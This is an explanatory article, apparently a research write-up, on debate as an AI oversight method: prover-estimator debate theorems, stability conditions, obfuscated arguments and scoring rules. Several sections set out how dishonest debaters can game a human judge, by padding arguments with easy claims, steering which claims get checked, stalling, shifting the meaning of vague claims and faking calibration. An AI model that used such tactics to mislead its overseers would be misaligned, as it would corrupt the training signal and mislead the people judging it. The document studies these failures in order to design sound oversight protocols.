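- At each division, the prover's average reward would change by less than δ if the protocol used the true answers to the subclaims instead of drawing them from the joint distribution. With the true answers, the rule gives the truth about the larger claim. The prover would then be betting on the difference between that truth and the estimator's earlier probability.
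- The earlier probability is itself indistinguishable from the truth, because it came from the joint distribution in the previous round. A bet on that difference therefore earns less than δ on average.

Together these limit the prover to less than 2δ per division. A similar argument applies to the judge's final assessment. If the estimator makes δ small enough, roughly η/(2d), the bets add at most about η in total.

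The remaining part of the prover's payoff is the initial prize, which it receives when a random draw from the estimator's probability matches its answer. By indistinguishability, this happens about as often as the prover's answer is correct. The prover can therefore raise its payoff by more than the margin only by answering more questions correctly.

### An estimator that exists but that nobody can construct

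To prove that suitable estimates exist, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use online gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a guess to reduce its current error. The estimator starts by giving every combination of true and false subclaims the same probability. If a test distinguishes these estimates from the truth by at least δ, the method shifts the probabilities in the direction the test indicates. It repeats this step until no test can distinguish the estimates from the truth by that much.

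Suppose each debate concerns a single claim, either short or long, and 80% of the short claims and 40% of the long ones are true. The estimator starts at 50% for every claim. A prover could gain 0.3 per short claim by saying "too low", so the method raises the estimate for short claims toward 80%. A prover could also gain 0.1 per long claim by saying "too high", so the method lowers the estimate for long claims toward 40%. If the prover has no better way to sort the claims than by length, the method stops there. By then it has removed every error that this prover could exploit, though it has not discovered which claims are true.

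The process must end because the estimates start at a limited distance from the truth, and each correction of a suitable size brings them closer to it on average. For q subclaims, the proof gives a limit of 9 × 2^q/δ² corrections, which is about 92 million for ten subclaims and δ = 0.01.

Nobody can carry out this construction, because deciding whether a test succeeds, and which way to shift the estimates, requires the true answers to the subclaims, and obtaining them could take an exponential amount of computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state that their algorithm "cannot be run". But the finished estimator contains only a list of corrections, not the true answers. Each correction specifies which test to run and whether to shift the probabilities toward its results or away from them. Given a new question, anyone with the list could run the estimator without knowing the true answers,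 by starting with equal probabilities and applying the corrections in order, consulting copies of the prover along the way.

The theorem therefore shows that an estimator of limited size can perform well against a given prover, but not how to find one. The hope is that ordinary training would lead a neural network to a similar estimator, since the network loses reward whenever the prover finds a profitable bet. But training could also stop improving the network well before that point, and *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) reports that training produced degenerate strategies in its experiments.

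### Why the size grows with 2^(3q)

The estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q) because q subclaims have 2^q possible combinations of true and false. The number of corrections can grow in proportion to 2^q, and each correction adjusts the probability of all 2^q combinations. Writing out the full joint distribution contributes another factor of 2^q in the paper's bound. The combined factor is 64 for two subclaims, about 33,000 for five, about a billion for ten and about 10^18 for twenty, so the fixed width q has to be small.

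Narrow decompositions avoid this growth but need more levels, and extra levels shrink the initial prize. The margin η must shrink too, because a margin larger than the prize would hide the difference between honest and dishonest provers. The table compares two ways to arrange about 1,000 leaves, with η set at 1% of the prize. The last column omits the unknown constant in the bound.

| Width q | Depth d | ρ | Initial prize | 2^(3q) | Bound on the estimator's size |
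|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 2 | 1/2,048 | 64 | 5 × 10^14 × n |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 1/256 | about 1 billion | 6 × 10^19 × n |

Either figure is far larger than the computation needed to write out 1,000 leaves, so the protocol can save computation only in much larger arguments. Even there, the savings depend on ρ. Each extra level multiplies the size of the full argument by q and divides the prize by ρ. The bound grows with the inverse square of the margin, so if the margin stays at a fixed share of the prize, each level multiplies the bound by about ρ². The bound falls below the size of a very large argument only if ρ² is less than q. With ρ = 4, this requires at least 17 subclaims per claim, and at 17, 2^(3q) is about 2 × 10^15.

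These are upper bounds, and a trained network might need much less. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention another construction whose size grows more slowly with the number of combinations but also depends on the number of weights in the debaters' neural networks. They leave open how small an estimator can be when ρ stays constant. Human effort is small in any case because the judge assesses only one leaf per debate.

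### A guarantee about averages

The soundness theorem concerns the prover's average payoff over a distribution of questions, such as a training set. It doesn't guarantee that the estimator will do well on any particular question. The construction corrects an error only if a test can gain at least δ from it on average. Suppose the estimator is completely wrong about one question in 1,000. Even a prover who recognizes those questions can gain at most 0.001 per question on average from a single bet on each. With δ = 0.01, the construction would not correct the error.

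The outcome of a single debate also depends partly on chance. In the example of the ten ranges, a dishonest prover who says "too low" comes out ahead in nine debates out of ten, so its payoff in one debate can't be used to judge whether its answer was right. The payoff works as a training signal because the occasional large loss cancels the frequent small gains, and the prover does better on average by answering correctly.

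Brown-Cohen and colleagues believe that any analysis of this problem has to concern averages, though they have not proved it. Because the guarantee concerns averages, it does not cover the prover's answers if developers train the debaters on one kind of question and then use the prover on another.

### What happens at equilibrium

The soundness theorem fixes a prover and then constructs an estimator to match it. This order corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader commits to a strategy, anticipating that a follower will respond as well as it can. Here the prover leads because the construction requires consulting a fixed prover.

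Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the prover answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly in every approximate equilibrium of this kind. An equilibrium is approximate if neither player can improve its average payoff by more than ε times the initial prize. With ε = 1%, the prover would answer more than 95% of the questions correctly.

The proof compares what a prover could earn by being honest with what a less accurate prover can earn. Measure all payoffs in units of the initial prize, and suppose that the prover answers a share γ of the questions wrongly:

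1. By soundness, with the margin set at ε, some estimator holds this prover to at most 1 − γ + ε.
2. The actual estimator is within ε of its best response, so the prover earns less than 1 − γ + 2ε.
3. By completeness, an honest prover with suitable arguments would earn at least 1 − 2ε against any estimator.
4. The actual prover is within ε of its best strategy, so it earns more than 1 − 3ε.
5. Steps 2 and 4 are compatible only if γ is less than 5ε.

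The conditions require that the prover can produce a stable decomposition for all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of the questions, and that it knows the correct answer to every subclaim for all but an equally small fraction. With ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and d = 3, that fraction is one question in 25,600. It has to be this small because the prover can lose about a full point in a single debate that goes wrong, which is 256 times the reward for a correct answer.

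The theorem also suggests updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover, so that the prover always learns from debates against an opponent that has adapted to it. In principle, developers could then judge from the prover's average payoff whether training had succeeded. If the prover answers nearly every question correctly, its average payoff should be close to the full prize. A much lower average would mean that it was often wrong or could not find suitable arguments.

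Brown-Cohen and colleagues estimate that a useful training signal would take on the order of ρ^d debates, compared with q^d when an opponent chooses branches at random. For ρ = 4, q = 10 and d = 3, that is 64 debates instead of 1,000. This estimate is based only on the average difference in reward, and random variation could raise the number considerably. Suppose the estimator correctly gives the last leaf a probability of 90%. The prover's final bet then has a standard deviation of 0.3, while the average difference in reward between a prover who is always right and one who is right 70% of the time is about 0.0012. The standard error would shrink to the size of that difference only after about 65,000 debates.

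In a comment on the post, Barnes admired the technical work but did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and she doubted that the protocol solved her original examples. She had always seen the difficulty as completeness, meaning the ability to accept true arguments that look like obfuscated ones. The estimator can fail here too, because the low probabilities that defeat an argument with a hidden flaw can also defeat a long argument without one.

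## The stability condition and the true arguments it rejects

When a claim depends on ten true subclaims, a dishonest estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability and say that exactly one is false, without saying which. Its estimates are coherent and put the larger claim at 0%. The honest estimator in the primality example gave the same distribution for ten ranges, one of which did contain a factor, so the judge cannot distinguish the two cases by their probabilities.

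If the judge could assess the ten subclaims directly, a prover who knew they were all true could say "too low" about any of them and gain 0.1. But if each subclaim depends on ten more, the estimator can spread its doubt again:

| Claims | Number in the full tree | Estimator's probability for each one the debate reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | 1 | 0% |
| After the first division | 10 | 90% |
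| After the second division | 100 | 99% |
| Leaves | 1,000 | 99.9% |

Each row is consistent with the one above it, so the prover gains nothing until the judge assesses a leaf. The judge finds the leaf true, and the prover gains 0.001 from an estimator that was completely wrong about the answer.

The estimator gains from this blanket doubt if the prize for the initial answer is larger than 0.001. With ρ = 4 and three divisions, the prize is 1/256, or about 0.004. The estimator gives up 0.001 to deny the prover that prize, so the honest prover earns about a quarter of what it would earn against an honest estimator. A prover who falsely answered "no" would have collected the whole prize. The estimator can do this without understanding the argument, as long as it knows that every step must hold.

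### The definition of ρ-stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude arguments of this kind from their guarantee with a condition called ρ-stability. Suppose that an estimator's marginal probability for each subclaim is within ε of the correct answer, which is 1 for a true subclaim and 0 for a false one. The estimator may link its doubts about different subclaims in any way it likes. The decomposition is ρ-stable if, for every ε and every such joint distribution,

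|implied probability of the larger claim − correct answer| ≤ ρε

A small ρ means that an estimator cannot be very wrong about the larger claim without being noticeably wrong about at least one subclaim.

In the paper's example, a claim holds if most studies of a drug support the drug, and two thirds of them do. With twelve studies, eight support the drug and the claim needs at least seven, so it still holds if one of the eight is wrong but fails if two or more are. If the estimator assigns each of the eight a probability ε of being wrong, the expected number of wrong studies is 8ε. The probability that at least two are wrong is therefore at most 8ε/2, or 4ε.

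The estimator can reach that limit by assigning probability 4ε to two of the eight studies being wrong, with every pair equally likely. Each study belongs to a quarter of the pairs, so the probability that it is wrong is exactly ε. This gives ρ = 4. To give the true claim 0%, the estimator must give the supporting studies an average probability of 75% or less, which offers the prover a much larger error to bet on.

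When a claim needs all q of its subclaims to be true, one false subclaim makes it false. The estimator can give probability ε to each of the q cases in which only one subclaim is false. The doubt about each subclaim is then ε, and the doubt about the larger claim is qε. That is the maximum, because the doubt about the larger claim can't exceed the sum of the doubts about its subclaims. A conjunction of q true subclaims therefore has ρ = q.

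Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a natural requirement when the steps depend on fuzzy human judgments. They compare it to the sensitivity analysis in a meta-analysis, in which researchers drop one study at a time and check whether the conclusion changes. A conclusion that depends on every one of a hundred uncertain judgments probably deserves some suspicion, but a correct mathematical proof also depends on every step.

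### How an honest prover earns its reward

Completeness guarantees that a prover with a true answer and a stable argument earns at least the initial prize, on average, against any estimator. The prover says "too low" about every true claim and "too high" about every false one. After each division, it chooses the subclaim whose marginal probability is furthest from the truth.

Let E₀ be the estimator's error about the initial answer, and let Eⱼ be its error about the subclaim that the prover chooses after the jth division. E_d is then the error about the leaf. The proof adds up the prover's average rewards:

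1. The initial answer earns (1 − E₀)/ρ^(d+1), because the random draw matches the true answer with probability 1 − E₀.
2. At the jth division, stability limits the error that the new joint distribution implies for the current claim to ρEⱼ. The prover has bet on the correct side, so before weighting it earns at least Eⱼ₋₁ − ρEⱼ. This may be negative.
3. The judge's assessment earns E_d.
4. Each round's weight is ρ times the previous one. The most that the prover can lose through ρEⱼ in one round therefore equals what it gains from Eⱼ in the next. These terms cancel, and only E₀/ρ^d remains.

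The total is at least (1 − E₀)/ρ^(d+1) + E₀/ρ^d. An honest estimator has E₀ = 0, which gives a total of 1/ρ^(d+1). Any error about the initial answer increases the prover's reward, so lying never helps the estimator.

Because of the fourth step, a prover can lose a bet and still gain overall. With the twelve studies, ρ = 4 and three divisions, suppose the estimator gives the true claim a probability of 80%. The estimator then gives each supporting study 80% but links the doubts in pairs, so its joint distribution implies only 20% for the claim. The prover has already said that 80% was too low, so it loses 0.6/64 on average, or about 0.0094.

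The prover next chooses one of the supporting studies and says that 80% is too low for that study too. If the estimator now truthfully states a joint distribution that implies 100% for the study, the prover gains 0.2/16, or 0.0125. The two bets together earn about 0.0031, and the initial prize adds another 0.0031 on average. The prover's total of about 0.0063 is more than the 0.0039 it would have earned with an honest estimator. If the estimator lies until the end, the judge's assessment exposes the error.

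This proof works against an estimator of any size, but it requires the prover to know the correct answer to every subclaim. Every level of the argument must also be stable, including the explanations of false subclaims. If the estimator is most wrong about a study that did not support the drug, the prover must be able to give a stable explanation of why the study didn't.

A stable decomposition doesn't help a prover who doesn't know the answers. Suppose x is composite and exactly one of ten ranges contains a factor. "At least one range contains a factor" is stable with ρ = 1, since the estimator can deny it only by denying the one true subclaim. But the prover would have to know which range to name to defend the claim, and nobody knows that for a number like RSA-2048.

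### Reward gaps for proofs and majorities

The reward gap is the difference in average reward between an honest prover and a lying one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' estimate of how many debates training needs corresponds to a gap of about 1/ρ^d, compared with 1/q^d when the opponent follows a random path. The table shows the gap for several kinds of argument, assuming ten subclaims per claim, three divisions, and the same ρ at every level.

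| The larger claim holds if | Subclaims that are true | ρ | Approximate reward gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most of the ten are true | 10 | 2 | 1/8 |
| Most of the ten are true | 7 | 3.5 | 1/43 |
| Most of the ten are true | 6 | 6 | 1/216 |
| All ten are true | 10 | 10 | 1/1,000 |

At ρ = 4, the gap is 1/64, about 16 times as large as for a conjunction. For conjunctions, the protocol offers no advantage over a random path. The completeness theorem guarantees a reward that is smaller by a further factor of ρ, or 1/256 at ρ = 4 and 1/10,000 at ρ = 10.

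The reward gap shrinks in proportion to the number of steps that must all hold, however the prover groups them. A proof with 1,024 steps can have ten levels with two subclaims per claim (ρ = 2) or two levels with 32 subclaims per claim (ρ = 32), since 2^10 and 32^2 both equal 1,024.

The revised paper leaves open whether a better protocol could avoid this condition. Li and colleagues partly answer this with a lower bound on the number of human judgments needed. Suppose a checker asks for 100 judgments on an argument with 1,000 leaves, all true and all necessary. However it chooses its questions, at least one leaf has at most a 10% chance of being checked. If only that leaf were false, the checker would notice a difference at most 10% of the time. To be right 90% of the time, a checker needs at least 800 judgments for this conjunction, compared with 52 for an argument with three levels and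 ρ = 4.

This bound assumes that every leaf asks a different question and that the only way to learn about human judgment is to ask for answers. In practice, an opponent might recognize a false lemma because it understands the mathematics, without searching through the proof. The bound doesn't rule out protocols that use such knowledge. Li and colleagues suggest looking for ways to relax the second assumption, though they doubt that the classical technique, which requires reading the code behind the answers, could work for human judgment.

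For mathematical subclaims, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a formal proof checker such as Lean. A computer would check every step, so debaters could use the whole proof as a single, reliably checked subclaim. Someone would still have to write the claim in formal language and check that the translation was right. This is reasonable for a lemma about prime numbers, but it would not help with the physics arguments, whose steps were ordinary sentences about water and ice.

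In other cases, the prover has to replace a chain with many partial pieces of evidence. In the paper's software example, a prover defends a large program by supplying reliable tests. The estimator may doubt that any one test is enough and still conclude from all of them together that the program probably works. Such tests support a claim about how the program usually behaves better than a claim that it never fails, because the latter depends on every case.

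### The 2025 definition and its correction

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability using conditional probabilities, and its main theorem did not hold. The July 2026 revision acknowledges the error in a footnote, uses marginal probabilities in the definition instead, and proves the theorem under the new definition.

The 2025 definition applied when an estimator's probability for each subclaim was within a fixed ε of the truth, given any answers to the earlier subclaims. The estimator's probability for the larger claim then had to be within ρε of the truth, with ρ less than 1, so errors had to shrink at every level of the argument. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example, an estimator who believes each subclaim with 90% probability should believe the main claim with, say, 95%.

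Suppose three studies all support a drug, and the claim needs two of them. If each study has at least a 90% chance of being right whatever happens with the others, the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 2.8%, so the claim's probability is at least 97.2%, which meets the 95% target. But if only the marginal probabilities have to be 90%, the estimator can give 5% to each of the three cases in which a pair of studies is wrong, and the claim's probability falls to 85%.

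| | June 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Error limit of ε applies to | Each subclaim, given any answers to the earlier ones | Each subclaim taken alone |
| Linked doubts | Mostly excluded | Allowed |
| Values of ρ | Below 1 | 1 or more |
| Lowest probability for the claim in the example | 97.2% | 85% |
| Growth in rewards per round | 80 times, for ε = 0.1 and ρ = 1/2 | ρ times |

Blanket doubt depends on dependence between subclaims, which the old definition leaves out. Suppose an estimator says that exactly one of ten true subclaims is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It gives each subclaim a probability of 90%, which is wrong by only 10 points. But it must give the tenth a probability of 0 if the first nine are true. Because that conditional probability is completely wrong, the 2025 condition places no limit on how wrong the estimator can be about the larger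 claim.

The new definition also changes the value of independent evidence. In 2025, Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed making arguments stable by replacing each human judgment with a majority vote over many independent pieces of evidence. John von Neumann used the same method to build reliable circuits from unreliable parts. If the doubts are independent, voting quickly makes them negligible.

Under the 2026 definition, majority voting does not make a conjunction stable, because an estimator can treat the pieces of evidence as failing together. Suppose ten necessary subclaims each rest on a majority vote over many true pieces of evidence. The estimator can assume that exactly one vote fails, with each equally likely to be the one, because half of its pieces are false. It then gives the conclusion 0% while giving each piece 95%. Without the votes, it would have to lower each subclaim to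 90% to get the same result. Stability is therefore harder to satisfy in the corrected paper, at least for arguments in which every step matters.

### Fractional block sensitivity

The revised condition matches fractional block sensitivity, which computer scientists already used to study how many inputs an algorithm must read. In a debate, a block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if reversing the answers to all of them at once would reverse the answer to the larger claim. Each sensitive block is given a weight, and the weights of the blocks containing any one subclaim can add up to at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that all the sensitive blocks can have under this rule.

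With twelve studies, eight of them in favor, the smallest sensitive blocks are the 28 pairs of supporting studies. Each supporting study belongs to seven pairs, so every pair can have a weight of 1/7, for a total of 4. If each supporting study has a value of 1/2, every sensitive block has a value of at least 1, because it contains at least two supporting studies. The eight values add up to 4, so no other choice of weights gives a larger total.

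Multiplying the block weights by ε gives the estimator's most damaging joint distribution. Each block's new weight is the probability that its subclaims are the ones with wrong answers. The limit of 1 per subclaim becomes a limit of ε on each doubt, and the total weight becomes the error about the larger claim. The largest possible error is therefore ε times the fractional block sensitivity, as long as ε is small enough that the probabilities sum to at most 1.

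An opponent can also use the values of 1/2 to choose which subclaim to examine. Li and colleagues use them in a protocol without stated probabilities. One debater, Alice, divides the claim into subclaims and says whether each is true or false. Her opponent, Bob, calculates the fractional block sensitivity of her answers. If it is above ρ, Alice loses immediately. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probability proportional to these values, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

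If Alice's initial answer is false, ρ = 4 and there are three divisions, Bob has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching her in each debate, and a 99% chance of catching her at least once in 293 debates. An honest Alice with a stable argument always wins. The protocol handles the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees hold for each question instead of on average.

The case for stated probabilities is weaker because random checks with the right weights are enough for stable arguments, provided that the rules reject unstable ones. Both protocols treat a correct proof with many steps like the obfuscated arguments that resemble it. Li and colleagues' protocol rejects the proof outright, while prover-estimator debate leaves its defender with almost no reward.

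### Whether losing true arguments leaves the problem unsolved

Barnes thinks the result should not greatly change opinions about obfuscated arguments, for a reason she gave in her comments on the post by Brown-Cohen and Irving. A judge who only needed soundness could always ignore every argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part is accepting the honest arguments, so by this standard a protocol that rejects long proofs has not solved the problem.

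Barnes hoped for a protocol that could accept a long, fragile argument if the debaters would know where any flaw was. They would know this for the proof of a primality test, but not for the argument about ranges of factors. Stability measures only how the conclusion depends on the steps, so it cannot distinguish these two kinds of argument.

Brown-Cohen and Irving anticipated this objection in their post, writing that the protocol needs stability "for usefulness, but not for safety". An honest prover with an unstable argument may lose its reward, but the soundness theorem still applies, so training should not teach the prover to obfuscate. The protocol is also better than ignoring every suspicious argument, because honest provers with stable arguments still earn a reward and nobody has to decide beforehand which arguments are obfuscated.

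Jacob Pfau, a co-author of a proposed safety argument based on debate, pressed Barnes on this point. He suggested that if obfuscation threatens only completeness, the result should significantly change the views of most people who had worried about obfuscation. He also expected language models to apply much of what they learn on checkable problems to less well-defined questions. Debate would then be valuable if it made this transfer more reliable without unacceptable drawbacks, even if it could not handle every true argument.

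The two sides agree on the mathematics, and Irving wrote that he agreed with Barnes's main comment, but they differ over what would count as progress. Barnes wanted a way to accept more honest arguments, and the lower bound from Li and colleagues supports her view that this remains hard. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider removing the reward for dishonesty valuable in itself and treat finding stable arguments as a separate problem.

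How much this matters depends on how many true answers have stable arguments. Barnes thought it was easy to find true answers without them. She cited Christiano's example of unsupervised translation, in which a model learns to translate without seeing any translated sentences and may translate a phrase correctly without being able to justify the translation to a person. But she allowed that such cases might be rare, and that the honest debaters in her physics experiments might have used the wrong tactics and could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

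When another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument, Barnes said that an argument had to be compact as well as stable. Adding evidence can make an argument more stable, but it also gives the judge more to explore, so Barnes cared most about how quickly a debate reveals who is dishonest. Irving added that the prover must know the answers to its subclaims. Otherwise, one could use algebra to rewrite any problem with plenty of redundant evidence that the prover might have no practical way to compute.

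Usefulness and safety are not fully separate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, which Pfau co-wrote, lists the absence of obfuscated arguments among the conditions for its case that a system is safe, and notes that its debate protocol needs the stability assumption to work. If developers rely on debate to train a system to be honest, and honest answers earn almost nothing, the safety case loses part of its support even though dishonest answers also earn nothing.

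Majority voting creates a more direct risk. Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned in 2025 that if developers use voting to make an argument stable, safety depends on the evidence being independent. Three studies that share one faulty dataset may all support a false conclusion, and the protocol does not check for such overlap. The post leaves open whether a human judge could reliably tell whether pieces of evidence are independent.

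Pfau proposed a test of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters would see a textbook proof and argue over whether it uses a particular theorem, while the judge would not see the proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that was correct but no textbook would use. The honest debater would have to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau did not know what independent evidence for that would look like.

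## How debaters can exploit the scoring

Under a proper scoring rule, a debater gets its best expected score by stating the probabilities it believes, provided that someone else chooses the claims and the judge checks them. In a debate, however, the debaters write most of the claims, decide how finely to divide them, and influence which ones the judge checks. A debater can use each of these powers to raise its score without improving its answer, even if the rules avoid the distortions caused by a single prize for the best score.

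### Padding an argument with easy claims

Suppose a judge rewards the debater with the lower average Brier score. One debater makes ten hard claims, seven of which are true, and gives each a probability of 70%. Its average score is 0.21. It then adds 90 claims that nobody would dispute, such as "ice floats on water", and gives each a probability of 100%. Its average falls to 0.021, although it knows no more about the hard claims. An opponent who understands the hard claims better and averages 0.17 on them now appears eight times worse.

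Using totals instead of averages does not fix this. If the judge adds up 1 minus the Brier score for each claim, a debater gains a full point for every easy claim and should make as many of them as possible. If the judge adds up log scores, a debater cannot gain more than zero from any claim and does best by making almost no claims. Adding a constant to a proper scoring rule does not change which probability a debater should state for a claim, but it does change whether the debater should make the claim.

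A better fix is to score both debaters on the same claims and reward each according to the difference between their scores, as Barnes and Christiano do. If both give 100% to "ice floats on water", neither gains from the claim. An easy subclaim also doesn't help the prover in prover-estimator debate, because the prover gains only when the estimator's probability is wrong.

Padding an argument with easy claims can still hide an error from a judge who checks claims at random. If one of ten claims is false, a single check has a 10% chance of finding it. If the debater adds 90 easy claims, the chance falls to 1%. An opponent who chooses which claim to check can skip the easy ones and bring the chance back to 10%, even without knowing which of the ten is false. But this works only if the opponent can recognize padding, and in an obfuscated argument the true steps look just as doubtful as the false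 one.

### Choosing the size of a step

Suppose a debater believes that two independent claims are each 90% likely to be true. It can state them separately or combine them into one claim that is 81% likely. This choice changes its expected score even though its beliefs are the same.

| What the debater states | Total expected Brier penalty | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Two claims at 90% | 0.180 | 0.090 |
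| One combined claim at 81% | 0.154 | 0.154 |

A debater can score better by merging steps if the judge adds up the scores for all the claims, and by splitting steps if the judge averages them. Rewarding each debater by the difference between their score and their opponent's removes this incentive when the two agree on the probabilities, because both are scored on the same claims.

When the debaters disagree, the number of claims still affects how much is at stake. Suppose one debater gives a claim 95% and the other gives it 80%. Under the log score, the first debater gains 0.17 nats relative to the second if the claim is true and loses 1.39 nats if it is false. If the same claim appears three times in different words, both figures triple. A debater can therefore repeat the points it expects to do well on and combine the others into fewer claims.

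Scoring each claim conditional on the earlier verdicts prevents this. Once the judge has ruled that the first version is true, both debaters give the rewordings 100%, so the rewordings don't change the score. With the log score, the total then depends only on the joint distribution each debater believes, no matter how anyone groups the steps. The Brier score lacks this property, and it also barely penalizes small errors spread over many steps. Conditional scoring still requires both debaters to notice when two claims mean the same thing.

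Prover-estimator debate fixes the number of divisions and subclaims in advance, so the prover can't choose how often the protocol scores it. However, a prover could divide claims unevenly, putting all the difficulty into one of ten subclaims and filling the other nine with obvious truths. After three such divisions, the debate would reach a claim as hard to judge as the original. The theorems of Brown-Cohen and colleagues exclude this by assuming a decomposition that always ends in questions a human can answer. In practice, a developer would have to enforce that condition.

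### Steering the debate toward favorable claims

Only the claims that the judge resolves affect the score. Suppose a dishonest debater gives 99% to each of ten claims and knows that one of them is false. If the judge checks all ten, the debater's average Brier score is 0.098. If the debater can keep the judge from checking the false claim, the average is 0.0001.

Dishonest debaters in OpenAI's physics experiments tried to stall and steer the debate. Barnes and colleagues describe one who pretended not to understand a question to play for time, then asked a new question to take control of the discussion. Dividing the debate into rounds made this harder but allowed another tactic. If a random draw decides which debater chooses the next claim, the dishonest debater can raise the same question whenever they get to choose, so the debate may never reach a claim that the judge understands.

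Barnes and Christiano responded with what they call recursion payments, which make stalling lower a debater's score. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they will give up a small part of their score to continue. If neither will, the debate ends. If only one will, that debater chooses the next claim, and if both will, a random draw decides which of them chooses.

The fee also applies to honest debaters. In the obfuscated argument with 1,024 leaves, an honest debater who states a full joint distribution leads by an average of only 0.0014 nats when the judge checks one leaf. If reaching that leaf takes ten rounds, a per-round fee above 0.00014 nats makes the honest debater lose on average. But at that fee, a dishonest debater could stall for 1,000 rounds and lose only 0.14 nats. No single fee suits both a debate about an obvious error and a debate about a well-hidden one.

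Prover-estimator debate solves this differently, by letting the debater who profits from the estimator's errors choose the leaf. A dishonest prover who steers toward a true leaf gains nothing on average if the estimator's probability for that leaf is right. But a proper scoring rule no longer guarantees good results for an honest forecaster when someone who knows the answers decides which forecasts count. The soundness theorem therefore assumes the estimator can consult copies of the prover.

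A debater can also mislead the judge while making only true claims. Barnes and colleagues found that dishonest debaters often set up the wrong framework for a problem and then filled it with statements that were individually correct. Five true claims at 99% lower a debater's score by only 0.05 nats in total, and they leave the opponent with no false claim to dispute. Barnes and Christiano therefore add to every round the question of which answer is better, given everything the debaters said in that round. The honest debater can pursue that question and explain why the true claims do not support the conclusion, but the judge must still be able to follow the explanation.

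Timing gives debaters another way to control what the judge examines. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a forum post from May 2026, discusses critics who save their best objection for the last turn, when nobody can reply. Its author, a former competitive debater, recommends several rules from American policy debate:

- Debaters cannot introduce new arguments in their closing speeches.
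- The speaking order changes partway through, so that the side defending the proposal speaks last.
- Each opening speech is followed by cross-examination.

These rules would make it harder to hold back an objection, although the judge would have to decide which arguments count as new. None of them concerns stated probabilities or how to score them. In the comments, an AI debate researcher recommended recursion payments and simultaneous speeches for the same problem. Another experienced debater thought human competitions were more useful for learning how debate fails, since contestants learn to speak very fast and use whatever jargon the judges reward.

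### Claims whose meaning can change

The judge's verdict on a claim depends on what the claim means, and a debater who words it loosely can choose its meaning later. Suppose a dishonest debater says there are five primes up to 10, when there are four. It claims that three are "between 0 and 5" and two are "between 5 and 10", and assigns each claim a probability of 99%. The debater lists 2, 3 and 5 if the judge examines the first claim, and 5 and 7 if the judge examines the second.

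Either way, the judge finds the claim true, and the debater loses only 0.01 nats. If the debater had to assign 5 to one interval in advance, one of the claims would be false, and the debater would lose 4.6 nats if the judge checked that claim. If the debater openly included 5 in both intervals, both claims would be true, but the opponent could object that 5 was counted twice.

Cross-examination forces the debater to choose one meaning. In Barnes and colleagues' example, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent to define "between 5 and 10" with inequality signs. The copy cannot tell which meaning will be more convenient later. It answers that the interval includes numbers greater than 5 and up to 10, which makes the second claim false.

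This works well for numbers, but many ideas need longer definitions than a judge has time to read. The physics debaters found it hard to refer precisely to a concept in 250 characters. Even after they settled whether "the iceberg" included its air bubble, "the displacement due to the iceberg" could mean the volume of ice below the waterline or the volume of water that the iceberg's weight displaces. The judge can't simply reject ambiguous statements, because honest debaters make them too.

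Vague claims also lower the scores of honest debaters. If there is a 30% chance that the judge will interpret a true claim in a way that makes it false, the debater should give it 70%. Its expected log score is −0.61, even if it is certain of the facts. Under the 2020 rules, debates are about which of two answers is better instead of whether a statement is true, to avoid some of these problems. Barnes and Christiano's example is "The King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false when France has no king. But the score then depends on what the judge considers a better answer, which may be just as open to dispute.

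### Calibration without knowledge

A forecaster who knows only the base rate can be calibrated. Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster can also become calibrated over time without knowing anything about the events, even if an adversary chooses them and there is no stable base rate.

The forecaster has to randomize. If it follows a fixed rule, an adversary can make it badly miscalibrated by choosing rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and dry weather otherwise.

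In one successful strategy, the forecaster uses only round figures such as 0%, 10% and 20%, and records how often it rains after each. Suppose the forecaster has said 60% on ten days, and it rained on eight of them, two more than expected. The forecaster has also said 70% on ten days, and it rained on five, two fewer than expected. The forecaster now tosses a coin to choose between 60% and 70%. The table shows how the size of each error changes.

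| Next day | If the forecast is 60% | If the forecast is 70% | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | From 2 to 2.4 | From 2 to 1.7 | +0.05 |
| No rain | From 2 to 1.4 | From 2 to 2.7 | +0.05 |

The total error grows by an average of only 0.05 per day, whatever the weather. It grows even more slowly if the figures are closer together.

The forecaster can always find a suitable choice. Rain can't be less frequent than a 0% forecast implies or more frequent than a 100% forecast does. If some figure has no error, the forecaster uses it. Otherwise, there must be two neighboring figures where the lower was too low and the higher was too high. When the two errors differ in size, the forecaster adjusts the odds of the coin toss. The strategy works as long as the weather cannot react to the toss.

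A debater who received the judge's verdict after each debate could use the same strategy. A developer who rewarded only calibration might therefore reward a debater who understood none of the arguments.

*Calibeating* (Foster and Hart, 2022) concludes that judges should test expertise with the Brier score rather than calibration alone, because the Brier score also rewards informative forecasts. But a poor Brier score does not show whether the forecaster is ignorant or the questions are hard, since nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on fair coin tosses.

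Researchers therefore looked for a test that would pass anyone who knew the true probabilities and fail anyone who didn't. According to *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013), the economist Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2003 that this is impossible for a broad class of tests, which use only the forecasts and the outcomes. If an informed forecaster is likely to pass such a test, an ignorant one can find a random strategy that is likely to pass whatever happens. The proof treats the test as a game against nature. Whatever process nature uses, a forecaster who knew it would probably pass. The minimax theorem then implies that a single random strategy will probably pass against every sequence of outcomes.

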